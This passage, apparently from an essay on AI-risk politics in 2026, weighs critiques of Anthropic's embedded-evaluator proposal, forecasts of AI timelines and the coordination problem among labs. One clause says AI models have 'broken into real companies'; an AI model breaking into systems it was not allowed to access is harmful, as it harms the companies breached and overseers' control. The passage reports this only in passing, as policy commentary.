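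Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company is probably paying them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because governments require banks to admit them. Amodei did call on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Karpf's argument is a good reason for governments to write the rules and pay the evaluators themselves, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

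Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, known for an influential 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, think such warnings focus on the wrong danger. In a reply to the 2023 pause letter, they and two co-authors argued that talk of powerful future AI draws attention from harms companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and spreading synthetic media. They wanted regulators to demand transparency and hold companies accountable. On this view, warnings about superintelligence help the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are and by shifting attention from the companies' conduct to the machines.

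This has some merit. Legislators have limited time, and the main proposals for federal AI law in December 2026 concern frontier models rather than working conditions or data. But voters do not seem to have been distracted. They worried about survival in the same autumn that candidates campaigned on jobs, bills and children, and if Lichtenberg is right, anger about present harms helped spread the warnings about future ones. Liability and public reporting of incidents would also help against both kinds of harm. The claim that AI is less powerful than its makers say has become less plausible now that models have broken into real companies.

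Other experts doubt the dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent prediction record, said 2047. If they are right, warnings about the next three years are a couple of decades early.

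The panel gave its answers in April and May, before the summer's acceleration in AI research became public. The milestone is also very demanding, since an AI could be dangerous long before it was better than nearly all lawyers, accountants *and* architects, and a median of 2050 allows a substantial chance of a much earlier date. The panel is still a useful check on people who work at the companies. In surveys that Anthropic published as *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff know more about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic. Technical knowledge doesn't remove such differences. Fisher and Severini cite Hinton's remark that optimists and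 pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he himself was "mildly depressed".

### Widely shared worry and no agreed response

By late 2026, some of the field's most eminent scientists and several company heads were warning of catastrophe, and a politician could repeat the warning without embarrassment. Yudkowsky had expected prominent researchers to keep calling AGI remote, and fear of it silly, until the last years before it arrived, which was wrong or at least too sweeping. The researchers who spoke out didn't need a single decisive sign first. Hinton spoke up, then others signed statements, then a junior researcher resigned and his senior colleagues agreed with him. This is much closer to the gradual build-up that Katja Grace described.

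Yudkowsky's more important prediction, that no sign would make everyone agree it was time to act, has held up so far. It has become acceptable to talk of imminent danger, but it has not become common knowledge that action is due. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had mixed reactions to Amodei's essay. Aguirre (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the world leaders who called for pacing and coordination at the UN in September, but said the situation required practical solutions. The people giving the warnings also want quite different things.

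| Who | What they want | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing AI research together | The US government, with other countries |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress, but no halt | Companies first, then governments |
| Bengio, in his October letter | Safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies | Individual researchers |
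| Sanders | An immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Congress, then other countries |

Bengio and Hinton also joined 400 scientists in October in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an immediate ban and argues that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". Laws and treaties take a long time, so Miotti is right that governments may be too late if they wait for the next incident before starting. But a government that accepts this still has to choose between a ban, a regulator and a set of tools for slowing down.

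Fear can make people act together without a leader if they all know what to do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He argues that the expectation of advanced AI could upset society in a similar way before the technology itself does. But frightened voters and AI researchers have no response as obvious as withdrawing their money.

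The companies show how little can change when everyone admits the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. About a week later Pachocki wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down. This was consistent with *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories had said that no company could safely slow down alone. Each company now knows that senior people at its rivals would like to slow down, but not that the rivals will. If each of four rivals independently had a 90% chance of keeping to a voluntary slowdown, the chance that all four would is about 66%. Pachocki also wanted binding rules.
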